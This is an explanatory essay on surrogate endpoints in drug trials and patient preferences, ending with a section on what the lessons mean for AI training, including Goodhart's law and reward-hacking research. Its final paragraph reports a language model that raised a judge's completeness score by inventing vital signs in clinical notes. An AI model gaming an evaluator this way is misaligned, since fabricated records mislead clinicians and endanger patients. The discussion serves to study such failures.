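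The 54 meta-analyses covered 109 pairs of a marker and an outcome. Only 59 pairs had a correlation or an R², and only ten of those had at least one result that met the team's standard for strong evidence (an R² of at least 0.72 or a correlation of at least 0.85). The other 50 pairs had only slopes or similar measures, and about half of those pairs had a statistically significant result. Statistical significance is a much weaker standard, because it shows that a relationship exists but not that the marker predicts the outcome well.

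A marker can be good even if it lacks a meta-analysis. The 22 markers without one include the disappearance of the hepatitis C virus from the blood, and a patient who stays free of the virus no longer has the infection. They also include urine drug tests for opioid addiction, which are much further from how a patient feels or functions. According to Craven (2024), in *Study*, the FDA says it needs at least meta-analyses before it accepts a marker for traditional approval. Yet 17 of the 22 were on the list for traditional approval. Joseph Ross, the review's senior author, told Craven that the agency should publish any better evidence it has.

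Ross named protein in the urine as a strong surrogate in primary glomerular disease, a group of disorders of the kidney's filters. In the blog post, the physician objects that the supporting meta-analysis covered only one of these disorders, IgA nephropathy. The physician also points out that a meta-analysis of estimated kidney function counted very low kidney function as part of the outcome. A marker will correlate well with an outcome that is partly a later reading of the same marker.

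Even respected markers had mixed results. Wallach's team found 11 meta-analyses for LDL cholesterol, but the blog post says only one found strong correlations, in trials of statins. Nine meta-analyses for HbA1c had inconsistent results. Reviews disagree about pressure inside the eye, a marker for glaucoma. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* calls it well established, while *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists it as a failure because lowering it did not protect patients' field of vision.

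### How far surrogate trials overstate benefit

Trials with surrogate endpoints tend to report larger effects than trials that measure outcomes patients care about. Ciani, Manyara and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate endpoints in trials*, say that surrogate trials overestimate health benefits by more than 40%. The figure comes from comparing 84 trials whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 whose main outcome was one patients care about. The average odds ratio was 0.51 in the surrogate trials and 0.76 in the others. After adjustment for differences between the trials, the ratio of the two was 1.46 (95% confidence interval 1.05 to 2.04).

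These were different trials of different treatments, so the comparison does not show that any particular drug's benefit was 46% smaller than it seemed. We should also expect a drug to affect the marker more than the outcome when the marker is one of several causes. In the invented example, the drug corrects the marker in 80% of patients and would reduce deaths by 48% even if everything went as predicted. The difference is misleading only if a doctor or patient takes the 80% as the benefit. In 101 trials of drugs for advanced colorectal cancer where researchers could compare both effects, effects on the surrogates were on average only 13% larger than effects on survival.

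Trial reports often give readers little help in judging a surrogate. Ciani and colleagues cite a review of 626 trials published in 2005 and 2006. A surrogate was the main outcome in 107 of them, and only about a third of those reports discussed whether it was valid. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports* (2024), which sets out standards for such reports, gives estimates that 20% to 78% of trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and the definition.

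### Moving a surrogate to a new setting

A validated surrogate is useful only if its relationship with the outcome holds in the next trial. In *Resilience Measures for the Surrogate Paradox*, Hsiao, Tian and Parast (2025) consider an earlier study with both marker and outcome data and a new study with only marker data. Standard methods assume that patients with the same marker reading and the same treatment have the same average outcome in both studies. Hsiao and colleagues instead ask how much the relationship would have to differ between the studies for the new treatment to do harm.

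Their method generates many alternative relationships within a chosen distance of the original, applies each to the new trial's marker readings, and calculates the effect on the outcome. The share of results that show harm is called the "resilience probability", so a high value is a bad sign despite the name. In the invented example, the new drug is predicted to prevent 24 deaths per 1,000 patients. It would do harm only if its patients' death rate were more than 2.4 percentage points above what the old relationship predicts at every marker reading. A doctor can then ask whether an excess that large is believable for a drug of this kind.

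The method's weakness is that researchers must choose the distance without outcomes from the new trial to show how far the relationship has moved. A researcher who considers only small departures will conclude that the drug is safe. Torcetrapib's effect on aldosterone would have been outside any range based on earlier cholesterol drugs. Hsiao and colleagues acknowledge that medical judgment has to come before or alongside their calculation. Other researchers estimate the probability of a paradox from the spread of results across earlier trials, but this requires many trials and an assumption about the shape of the spread.

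A trial never observes the same patient both with and without treatment. If 5% die in each group, the drug may have done nothing, or it may have saved 50 people per 1,000 and killed 50 others. In *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) consider a range of such possibilities that fit the data and score the marker by how well it predicts individual benefit in the worst of them. The score falls toward zero when the data cannot rule out that improvement in the marker goes with a worse outcome.

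Their method can also transfer a surrogate to a different population, such as one with older or sicker patients. It assumes that patients with the same recorded characteristics would respond in the same way in both populations. That is reasonable when a hospital applies a drug's trial results to its own patients taking that drug, but it doesn't help with a new drug whose side effects are unknown. Their demonstration is also an easy case, because they predicted the change in kidney function at two years from the change at 18 months.

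### The case for surrogates

Blood pressure is a strong surrogate for stroke because drugs that lower it by different mechanisms have prevented strokes in outcome trials, and those drugs are unlikely to share an off-target benefit that explains the results. Craven counts ten meta-analyses for blood pressure, more than for any other marker in Wallach's review except LDL cholesterol. A particular drug that lowers blood pressure could still be harmful. Yin and colleagues cite an observational study that linked calcium channel blockers, a common class of blood-pressure drug, to more heart attacks, though doctors may have given those drugs to sicker patients.

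HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, is even more directly connected to the disease, because the virus causes AIDS. The blog post describes a meta-analysis in which getting the load below 200 copies per milliliter strongly predicted less progression to AIDS or death at 48 weeks. A threshold of 50 copies did not predict this as well. Suppression also practically eliminates transmission. But one of the author's patients had undetectable virus for ten years while her immune cells stayed very low, and she developed cancer and repeated infections. Viral load is therefore an excellent measure of whether the drugs are controlling the virus, but it doesn't measure the patient's health as completely.

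The FDA approved empagliflozin, the diabetes drug sold as Jardiance, based on glucose results two years before it accepted that the drug reduced cardiovascular deaths. Hsiao and colleagues use this case to illustrate the benefit of early approval. Patients did gain from the earlier approval, but most of the protection probably came from beneficial off-target effects rather than from lower glucose.

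Trial length also affects which drugs companies develop. In a 2015 study cited by the Institute for Progress, blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumors. Short-term surrogates were the basis for 92% of drug approvals in blood cancers, compared with 53% in solid tumors. The study estimated that bringing a drug to market one year sooner raises investment by 7 to 23%. Blood cancers differ from solid tumors in other ways, and more investment in drugs doesn't necessarily mean patients live longer, but companies clearly have a reason to avoid diseases in which a trial would take ten years.

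The strongest argument for early approval is that patients die while they wait. Suppose 100,000 people have the high marker in the invented example, and an outcome trial would delay approval by three years. If the drug works as predicted, it prevents 24 deaths per 1,000 people a year, so 7,200 people die because of the delay. If the drug causes six extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, early approval kills 1,800 people over the same period. Early approval saves lives on average if the drug has more than a 20% chance of working. If the marker is only a sign of damage and the drug causes 30 extra deaths per 1,000 people a year, the chance must be above 56%.

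This calculation assumes that the company completes the outcome trial after approval and that doctors stop prescribing the drug if it fails. Without the trial, a harmful drug keeps hurting patients for as long as they take it. The calculation also assumes that patients have no other treatment. That was true for many people with HIV in the early 1990s, who were likely to die before a long trial could finish. A person with high cholesterol today can take a statin while researchers test whether a new drug prevents heart attacks, so waiting harms them much less.

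## What patients want from treatment

Most of the trials that exposed harmful drugs did so by counting deaths. How patients feel and function is also a clinical outcome in its own right, and some people would accept a shorter life in return for relief from severe symptoms. Heart failure is a good condition for testing whether patients put survival first, because some treatments for it relieve symptoms but shorten life, while others lengthen life without relieving symptoms.

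### Milrinone and the PROMISE trial

In heart failure, the heart pumps too little blood and fluid backs up into the lungs and legs, which leaves patients tired and breathless. Milrinone makes the heart contract more strongly and widens the blood vessels. *Home Inotropes in Advanced Heart Failure*, a review of such drugs, describes research from the late 1980s in which a 48-hour infusion of milrinone helped the heart pump more blood and lowered pressure in the lungs' blood vessels.

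Baim, Colucci and colleagues, in *Survival of patients with severe congestive heart failure treated with oral milrinone*, followed 100 people who took milrinone long term. After a month, 51% of the 94 patients they assessed had improved by at least one class on the New York Heart Association's four-class scale of symptoms. But 39% of patients died within six months and 63% within a year. Everyone took milrinone, so the study could not show whether the drug caused the improvement or the deaths.

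*Effect of oral milrinone on mortality in severe chronic heart failure* (Packer, Carver and colleagues, 1991) reports the PROMISE trial, which randomly assigned 561 patients to milrinone tablets and 527 to placebo, on top of standard drugs. All had heart failure in one of the two most severe classes. The investigators stopped the trial five months early. After a median of about six months, 168 patients on milrinone (30%) and 127 on placebo (24%) had died, or one extra death for every 17 patients treated. Mortality was 28% higher on milrinone (95% confidence interval 1% to 61%), and 53% higher among patients in the worst class, who have symptoms even at rest. Packer and colleagues could not identify how milrinone increased mortality.

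Doctors still use milrinone, now usually as a continuous infusion. Some patients receive it while they wait for a heart transplant or a mechanical pump. *Patient Attributes Associated With Better Long-Term Outcomes on Palliative Milrinone* explains that patients who can have neither receive it as palliative care, to improve their symptoms. Someone who cannot cross a room without gasping may reasonably prefer four months with milder symptoms to six months without relief. *Twelve-Month Survival on Chronic Continuous Milrinone Infusion and Proarrhythmic Complications* warns that long-term use can cause dangerous heart rhythms, but a patient who knows this may still want the drug.

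This reasoning depends on the drug providing relief, and the trial evidence for that is weak. In PROMISE, more patients were hospitalized on milrinone than on placebo (44% against 39%), and more fainted. In a later trial, OPTIME-CHF, patients admitted with worsening heart failure who received infusions did not have shorter stays or fewer readmissions within 60 days. Neither trial tested long-term infusion in people with no other options, so the drug may still help some of them. But better blood flow is a marker, and it could fail to predict relief as it failed to predict survival.

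### Trading time for relief

Researchers use a method called the time trade-off to find out how many patients would accept a shorter life in exchange for better health. In *End-of-life preferences of elderly patients with chronic heart failure* (2011), Brunner-La Rocca, Rickenbacher and colleagues asked patients in a heart failure trial whether they would prefer two years in their current health or one year in excellent health. Those who chose one year were then offered six months in excellent health, and those who chose two years were offered 18 months. The questions continued until the patient found the two options equally good.

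The average patient was 77, and three-quarters had severe symptoms. Of the 555 who answered, 74% would not give up any time. The rest split about evenly among those willing to give up at most six months, six to twelve months, and more than a year. Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues point out that this contradicts the common belief that elderly patients care more about quality of life than length.

Other studies have found patients more willing to trade survival time for quality of life. In *Changing preferences for survival after hospitalization with advanced heart failure* (2008), half of the patients would not give up any survival time, according to NEJM Clinician. In *Preferences of heart failure patients in daily clinical practice* (2013), 61% of 100 patients, whose average age was 70, gave more weight to quality of life than to longevity. The studies recruited different kinds of patients,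 so none of these percentages applies to heart failure patients in general.

The answers can be turned into a rough guide to treatment. A patient who finds 18 months in excellent health as good as 24 months in their current health values a current month at 18 ÷ 24, or 0.75 of a healthy one. Suppose a drug shortens life from 12 months to 9 but closes half the gap between the patient's current health and excellent health. The value of each option, in months of excellent health, is

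value = months of life × value of each month

| Months out of 24 the patient would give up | Value of a current month | 12 months without the drug | 9 months with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 12.0 | 9.0 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 9.0 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| 18 | 0.25 | 3.0 | 5.6 |

The drug is worth taking only for patients who would give up more than about 10 of the 24 months. In Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues' study, somewhere between 9% and 17% of those who answered would do so.

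The calculation assumes that each month in a given state of health is worth the same as the last, which isn't true for everyone. *Understanding decision-making strategies in discrete choice experiment tasks when valuing health states* reports interviews with Australian adults who chose between imagined lives. Almost half showed that they would put up with a very poor state of health rather than die immediately, but would prefer a shorter time in it. Their limits on that time ranged from three months to two years.

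Doctors cannot easily guess which patients belong to the minority who would trade survival time for better quality of life. Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues found that older patients, women and people with more symptoms were more willing to trade, but even in the group their model rated most likely to do so, 52% would not. Of the 85 patients who were willing at the start and answered again a year later, 54 had changed their minds. The resuscitation orders in hospital records also contradicted what patients said they wanted in 32% of cases. A doctor considering a drug like milrinone therefore has to ask patients what they prefer, and to do so more than once.

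### Survival with disability

The time trade-off compares a longer life with a healthier one, but a life-saving treatment can leave the patient disabled. Fried and colleagues (2002), in *Understanding the treatment preferences of seriously ill patients*, questioned 226 people aged 60 or older who had a limited life expectancy because of cancer, heart failure or lung disease. They described treatments that differed in burden (hospital time, tests and invasive procedures) and in outcome, and said that the patient would die without treatment.

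Fried and colleagues found that 98.7% of patients would accept a low-burden treatment that restored their current health. Of these patients, 11.2% would refuse it if the burden were high, 74.4% if it would leave them with severe functional impairment, and 88.8% if it would leave them with severe cognitive impairment. When the odds of a bad outcome were varied, fewer patients accepted a treatment that risked impairment than one that risked death, so many of them apparently considered severe impairment worse than dying.

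A trial that counts only deaths would miss this. Suppose a treatment saves 100 people, 60 of whom have severe cognitive impairment afterward. If they share the views of Fried and colleagues' patients, about 53 of the 60 would have refused treatment had they known the outcome. The trial would count 100 lives saved, but fewer than half of those patients would have chosen their outcome in advance. But they might feel differently afterward. Brunner-La Rocca and colleagues cite earlier research in which, as people's health declined, they became more willing to accept treatment that would leave them in reduced health.

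Researchers have also asked patients to rank broad goals. *Health outcome prioritization to elicit preferences of older persons* (2011) introduced a tool on which people score four outcomes: staying alive, maintaining independence, reducing pain and reducing other symptoms. Sathanapally, Chudasama and colleagues (2024), in *Health outcome priorities of people with multiple long-term conditions*, gave the tool to 2,454 people aged 45 or older at 19 English general practices. Among the 884 who gave each goal a different score, 44% put staying alive first, 33% maintaining independence, 14% reducing pain and 10% reducing other symptoms. People over 65 were more likely than younger people to put independence first, and unemployed people were less likely than those in work to put staying alive first.

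The other 64% either gave two goals the same score or left one out. Some may have found the task confusing, but many may have cared about several goals about equally. In the whole group, the median scores out of 100 were 98 for staying alive, 97 for independence, 92 for pain and 87 for other symptoms. A ranking makes small differences like these look like firm priorities. *Living longer or living better*, a survey of head and neck cancer survivors, allowed for a middle position. In that survey, 53% favored quality of life, 22% favored a longer life and 25% weighted them equally.

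Survival is therefore a goal for nearly all of these patients and the most important one for many, but comfort and independence are also goals in their own right, not just proxies for survival. A patient may want to keep living at home even if it won't lengthen their life.

### Final and instrumental value

Philosophers have a more precise way to describe these differences. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues that people often merge two distinctions by treating "intrinsic" as the opposite of "instrumental". The first distinction is between final goods, which people want for their own sake, and instrumental goods, which they want for the sake of something else. The second is between intrinsic goods, which have their value in themselves, and extrinsic goods, which get it from another source.

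Merging the two hides the possibility that something is worth having for its own sake even though its value depends on something else. *A Distinction in Value* (1999) explains that philosophers traditionally thought this impossible, because they equated valuing a thing for its own sake with valuing it for its internal properties. Langton's *Objective and Unconditioned Value* (2007) illustrates the possibility with Kant's view of happiness. Everyone wants happiness for its own sake, but Kant thought it good only in a person of good will, which makes it a final good whose value is conditional.

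Survival may be like this for many of Fried and colleagues' patients, who wanted to live, but not with severe cognitive impairment. They may have valued being alive for its own sake, as long as they could still think and recognize their families. Their preference doesn't show that they valued life only as a means, as they might value a low cholesterol reading.

People also differ in why and how much they value survival. Some of the Australian interviewees kept extra years because they wanted time with loved ones or hoped for a medical breakthrough, and others because they believed that life has inherent value. *What Makes the Time Tradeoff Tick?* reports that, in studies from five research centers, people who cared more about prolonging life gave up fewer years. Two patients can give the same answer to a trade-off question for different reasons, so a change in circumstances, such as a grandchild's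 wedding being moved earlier, might change only one patient's answer.

Patients value a marker for itself if they would still want a better reading when nothing else changed, including their symptoms, their risk of disease, the length of their life and their doctor's opinion of them. Dalcetrapib came close to offering this choice, since it raised HDL cholesterol without reducing heart attacks or strokes. Hardly anyone who knew this would take it every day, so patients value higher HDL only for the benefits they expect from it. They would want relief from breathlessness, however, even if it changed nothing else.

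One of Langton's examples shows a gap in the test. Rudolph values his wedding ring because of its connection with his marriage, not for its effects or for its own sake. A patient could value a glucose reading in the same way if they had promised a dying parent to keep it under control. They would still want the reading if it had no effect on their health, but only because of the promise. A doctor should ask why a patient answers "yes" before treating the answer as evidence that they value the reading for its own sake.

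The test also shows only what a patient values, which may differ from what is valuable. Langton notes that penicillin had instrumental value for thousands of years before anyone knew it did, and that a miser values money for its own sake although it is useful only for what it buys. A patient who has never heard of retinopathy may not care about HbA1c, but controlling it could still save their sight.

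### Reassurance and value capture

A good reading can also help patients feel better. They may sleep better that night, and that relief is a real benefit even if the treatment does nothing for the disease. But the reading is still only a means to peace of mind. Most patients feel relieved because they think it predicts their health, and most of the relief would disappear if they learned that it didn't. A trial could measure this benefit directly by asking patients how anxious they are. It would still need to count deaths, because a patient on encainide could have been reassured by a recording with no premature beats even though the drug increased the risk of death.

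A harder case is the patient who comes to care about the number itself. In *Value Capture*, Nguyen (2024) describes a person whose values are rich, subtle or still forming. An institution or a device presents a simplified version of those values, often as a number, and the person comes to make decisions mainly by that version without adapting it to their life. Nguyen's main example is a couple on vacation in Europe who skipped the opera because it didn't involve enough steps for their fitness trackers. His book *The Score* has since brought the idea to a wider audience.

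People can use a number as a target without value capture. In Nguyen's account, someone can aim at a step count for a few months, then consider whether they feel better and change or drop the target if they don't. Most people with diabetes need a numerical target because they cannot feel gradual damage to their eyes and kidneys.

He also describes a subtler form, application capture, in which people describe their values as before but judge each day by the number. A patient might sincerely say that they want a low reading only for their health, then turn down every dinner with friends that could raise it. Such a patient would answer "no" to the test but live as though the answer were "yes". Their reaction to a change in medical advice is more revealing. When a patient becomes frail and their doctor loosens the HbA1c target, someone who used the number to protect their health should be glad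 to relax, but one who judges each day by it may feel that they are failing.

It is less clear what a doctor should do for a patient who knowingly wants the number for its own sake. Many people buy trackers hoping the score will motivate them, and Nguyen accepts that value capture can be voluntary and is sometimes worthwhile. His objection is that people flourish when they adjust their goals in response to how their lives are going, which a standardized number does not let them do. That is a good reason for a doctor to question the patient's goal, but not to override it. If the patient understands the risks and still prefers a flat glucose curve to dinner with friends, the choice is theirs. The doctor can still refuse to prescribe more insulin when a lower reading would be dangerous.

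### Inferring a goal from a glucose log

Suppose a software system infers what a patient wants from their behavior. The patient records their glucose every morning and refuses dessert every evening. The system tests two explanations. The patient might want low glucose for its own sake, or they might want to keep their sight and see low glucose as the way to do it.

The rule for updating the odds between two explanations is

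new odds = old odds × P(behavior if they want low glucose) ÷ P(behavior if they want to keep their sight)

Both kinds of patient have good reason to check their glucose and avoid sugar. If each would refuse dessert on 90% of evenings, even a year of refusals doesn't change the odds that a patient is one kind rather than the other. More data of the same sort can make the system very good at predicting what the patient will do at dinner without showing why.

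To separate the explanations, the system needs a choice in which low glucose and good sight conflict. One such choice is more informative than the whole year of dessert choices. Suppose a doctor offers a patient two treatments. The first lowers HbA1c by another percentage point but doesn't help the eyes further. The second leaves HbA1c unchanged but halves the risk of blindness. Suppose 95% of patients who want to keep their sight would choose the second, compared with 10% of those who want low glucose for its own sake. If the two explanations were equally likely at first, a patient who chooses the second treatment is 9.5 times as likely to want to keep their sight as to want low glucose itself, a probability of about 90%.

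The choice shows what the patient wants only if the patient understands it. Lower glucose usually protects the eyes, so a patient who has heard this for years may not believe that the first treatment is an exception, and might choose it to keep their sight. The system could then mistake a false belief for a strange goal. The choice also can't rule out motives the system never considered. The patient may be refusing dessert to please a worried daughter, or may not like sweet food.

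Asking the patient would settle many of these questions quickly, but because of application capture, the answer may not match how they live. If a patient says they want to keep their sight but chooses the treatment that only lowers HbA1c, they may have misunderstood the options or come to care about HbA1c itself. The doctor should find out which before prescribing anything.

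## How far the lesson carries over to AI systems

Unlike encainide, which suppressed irregular heartbeats, and torcetrapib, which raised HDL, an AI system is often designed to score well on a test, because training adjusts its behavior until a chosen measure improves. This difference makes some failures from the drug trials more likely in AI and others less likely.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

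In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

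| Variant | What goes wrong | Closest medical case |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The best scores are partly luck | The pilot study for CAST, where premature beats fell enough to count as a success in 37% of patients on placebo |
| Extremal | The proxy moves into a range where its old relationship with the goal no longer holds | Normal hemoglobin in kidney patients, if the high level is itself dangerous |
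| Causal | Someone changes the proxy directly, which leaves the goal where it was | Dalcetrapib, which raised HDL without preventing heart attacks |
| Adversarial | Someone with a different goal exploits the proxy | A clinic paid for HbA1c readings below 7% that concentrates on patients at 7.1% |

The regressional variant is the mildest. Suppose a developer scores many dosing policies, and each score is the policy's true benefit plus a random error that varies about as much as the benefit does. On average, about half of the top scorer's lead over a typical policy will be real and half will be luck. Choosing the best of 1,000 policies instead of the best of 10 roughly doubles both the real gain and the error, so the score overstates the benefit by more, but patients still gain from the wider search. The other variants are more dangerous because a policy with a higher score can give patients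 no benefit or even harm them.

Torcetrapib fits none of the four variants well. It lowered LDL, and nothing in the trial suggests that LDL had stopped affecting the arteries. Its harm probably came from off-target effects. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss goals that depend on several factors when the proxy tracks only some of them, but in their model the other factors vary on their own, whereas torcetrapib changed them, for example by raising blood pressure. Rosiglitazone likewise caused heart failure while HbA1c remained an accurate measure of glucose. Nobody can assign the extra deaths in ACCORD to a variant without knowing their cause.

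Goodhart's law therefore doesn't fully explain the drug failures. A developer who asks only whether a measure will stay reliable once it is optimized could overlook a harm unrelated to the measure.

### A model of incomplete goals

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) asked when optimizing an incomplete goal makes people worse off. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one feature means less of another. The person gives a machine a proxy goal that includes only some of the features, and the machine keeps increasing the proxy's value for as long as it can.

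The model's basic result is that when the machine reaches the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy is at its minimum. Suppose one of these features were still above its minimum. The machine could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources for a feature that the proxy includes. This would raise the score, so the original score could not have been the highest possible.

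This example is adapted from Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosopher's critique of the model. Let x be a patient's glucose control and y everything else they care about, such as free time and meals with friends. The patient's true utility is x + y, and the limit on resources is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The machine maximizes only x.

| Stage | x (glucose control) | y (everything else) | True utility |
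|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3.00 | 3.00 | 6.00 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3.00 | 6.58 |
| Trading y for x | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
| Trading y for x | 4.17 | 1.00 | 5.17 |
| y at its minimum of 0 | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |
| If y could fall to −5 | 4.32 | −5.00 | −0.68 |

The machine helps at first because it uses resources that were idle. After that, each improvement in glucose control requires giving up more than the last, and the patient ends up worse off than at the start. The machine comes close to the best possible result early on (a utility of 6.64, with x and y both at 3.32), then moves away from it.

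Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalizes the last row. It assumes that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, a condition mathematicians call compactness. Diminishing returns are the usual reason this condition holds. Under it, optimizing the proxy will eventually push utility below any given level, however low, provided that some feature missing from the proxy can fall far enough.

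Neth has two objections to this theorem. The first is that the result depends mostly on the proviso. If the patient in the example starts with x and y both at 2, the machine raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, because y cannot fall below zero. The second is that the compactness condition excludes any patient for whom there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth considers this exclusion implausible, since optimizing a proxy can obviously hurt someone even if the damage has a limit.

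He proposes a simpler condition, Actual Balance. It holds when some feature missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Maximizing the proxy must then eventually make things worse. The condition requires only that people can say which states are better than today's, without putting a number on each. It is plausible in medicine, because most patients would rather keep their present glucose control than have perfect control but no free time, no pleasure in food and no money left after paying for treatment.

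Both versions describe where optimization ends but not how soon the damage begins. NeurIPS's summary of its reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) recommends the paper's formal treatment of the problem but records a concern about how far the results apply to real settings. Several of the assumptions fail in medicine. More is not always better for a marker such as hemoglobin or glucose. A drug trial tests a fixed dose or a fixed target, so nobody keeps pushing the marker upward indefinitely. Torcetrapib did not raise HDL by using up resources that had kept patients' blood pressure down.

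The model fits treatment burden much better. A doctor or a program that aims only for lower HbA1c can keep adding drugs, appointments and finger-prick tests, each of which takes some of the patient's time and money. Neth also shows that the basic result holds even when people don't value the proxy itself. If a patient cares only about x and the machine maximizes only y, the machine will drive x to its minimum whenever the two compete. A marker such as HbA1c is closer to this case.

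### What search adds

A drug company may screen thousands of compounds, but once it has chosen one, the marker used in the trial doesn't change what the drug does. An AI system's behavior, however, depends on the measure used to train it, so if the measure has a flaw, training can produce behavior that exploits it.

Suppose one in 100 possible policies gets the top score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. A developer who picks a policy at random has a 1% chance of choosing one of these, but one who tests 100 random policies and keeps the highest scorer has a 63% chance. With 1,000 policies, the developer is almost certain to choose one. Modern training methods effectively compare far more than 1,000, so a measure that looks accurate in ordinary use may be unsafe as a training target.

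Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that some distortion is unavoidable. They borrow a model from economics in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them. In their version, an AI system divides limited effort between the qualities of its work according to these weights:

weight on a measured quality = λr + (1 − λ)w

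weight on an unmeasured quality = (1 − λ)w

Here w is how much the quality really matters, r is how strongly the evaluation rewards it, and λ is how far the evaluation, rather than the designer's real goal, determines what the system does. An unmeasured quality always has too little weight compared with a measured one.

This distortion can be unavoidable without being serious, depending on λ. Suppose two qualities matter equally, the evaluation rewards only one of them (with r equal to w), and the value of each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. The ideal split of effort is 50–50. If λ is 0.5, the unrewarded quality gets 20% of the effort and the total value of the work falls by 5%. If λ is 0.9, it gets 1% and the total value falls by 23%.

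Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as systems gain tools, such as access to medical records, a prescribing system and a calendar. Each tool can go wrong by itself, and so can each combination. If a fifth of all pairs interact, a system with five tools has at least seven things to check and one with 50 tools has at least 295. A developer who adds one check per tool would cover 71% of these things in the five-tool system and 17% in the 50-tool system.

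Wang and Huang count every possible error as a separate item to measure, but a clinical outcome can cover many errors at once. A trial that counts deaths includes those caused by a drug interaction, a missed appointment or a wrong dose, even if nobody listed these errors in advance. CAST showed that encainide was dangerous even though nobody knew the mechanism. Wang and Huang's argument is therefore stronger against evaluations built from long checklists than against outcome trials.

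### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Software that recommends an existing drug carries a smaller risk of unsuspected off-target effects than a new drug like torcetrapib did. The software cannot give the drug a new side effect. It can only recommend the drug for the wrong patient, at the wrong time or in the wrong amount. Vasopressin, for example, has been through large randomized trials, so doctors have some idea of the harm that a vasopressin policy might do. However, changing many patients' doses at once could still expose a danger that the earlier trials missed.

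Software is also easier to correct than a drug. Pfizer could not alter torcetrapib to remove its effect on aldosterone, so it abandoned the drug. A company that discovers a bad dosing rule can replace it everywhere within days. But if the company records only the share of readings in range, it may not discover the problem, and faster updates will let it improve the wrong measure more quickly.

Frequent updates also make evidence about AI systems go out of date, whereas a drug trial from 1994 still applies to the same tablet today. If the company has changed the reward or retrained the model, doctors can learn little from a three-year trial of one version about the version released in the fourth year.

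Drugs and medical AI differ most in how they are tested. Regulators approve many drugs on surrogate evidence alone, but outcome trials often follow, as they did for rosiglitazone. Health software has much less evidence from outcome trials. Clinics already use dialysis dosing software and AI-assisted colonoscopy without results from a large one. The drug cases show that good results on a marker do not rule out harm, though they do not show that medical AI is harmful.

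### The algorithm that predicted cost

A proxy can also do harm when no system is searching for ways to exploit it. US hospitals and insurers use prediction software to choose patients for care-management programs, which provide extra nurses and appointments to people with complicated illnesses. By industry estimates, such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used tools, using records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

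The software used a year of insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores in the top 3% for its program and asked doctors to consider anyone else in the top 45%.

Cost seems a reasonable stand-in for illness because sicker people generally need more care, but it also depends on whether they get that care. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, care for Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less a year than care for White patients. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including trouble getting to appointments, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. The software therefore gave a Black patient a lower score than an equally sick White patient. At the score that triggered automatic identification, Black patients had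 an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The software predicted cost accurately. Among patients in the top 5% of scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. An auditor who checked only whether the software predicted cost equally well for both groups would have approved it. More data or a better model would not have helped, because even a perfect prediction of cost would have favored patients who find it easier to get care.

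Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The team also tested a way to reduce the problem measured in the simulation, by training new models on the same kind of data with different targets. When the target was total cost, 14.1% of the patients in the top 3% were Black, compared with 26.7% when the target was the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. The model trained on chronic conditions was worse at identifying high-cost patients. Those it selected accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for those selected by the cost model.

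Doctors' judgment corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who entered the program, compared with the 18.3% expected if doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%. So a human who reviews a system's recommendations may be a weak safeguard, especially if the system also selects whose records the human sees.

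Counting chronic conditions is a better proxy for need, but it gives a mild condition the same weight as a severe one. It also misses illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed, which may be more common in people who see doctors less. The program aimed to help the patients who would benefit most, and they are not always the sickest. To learn who benefits, a hospital would have to enroll some eligible patients at random and compare their health with that of those not enrolled.

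### Outcome trials and measures kept out of training

An outcome trial is the most reliable safeguard, and it can be much cheaper for software than for a new drug. A hospital can switch between two versions of the software in random order, as in the VASSPR trial of vasopressin, and use its existing records to count deaths and admissions. Patients or the bodies that represent them still have to agree, and the trial must be large enough to detect a modest harm.

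Between trials, developers can keep some measures out of training. Because the system is not trained to improve these measures, they can reveal problems with the reward. But if developers repeatedly select versions that do well on one of them, they are optimizing for it too, only more slowly, and it gradually becomes less independent. They therefore need to reserve at least one outcome for the final decision.

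Neither safeguard helps a developer repair a bad reward before release. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to do this on a language model that writes clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments. A second model, the judge, scored each note for completeness. It gave higher scores to notes that recorded vital signs such as pulse and blood pressure, so the first model could raise its score by inventing them.

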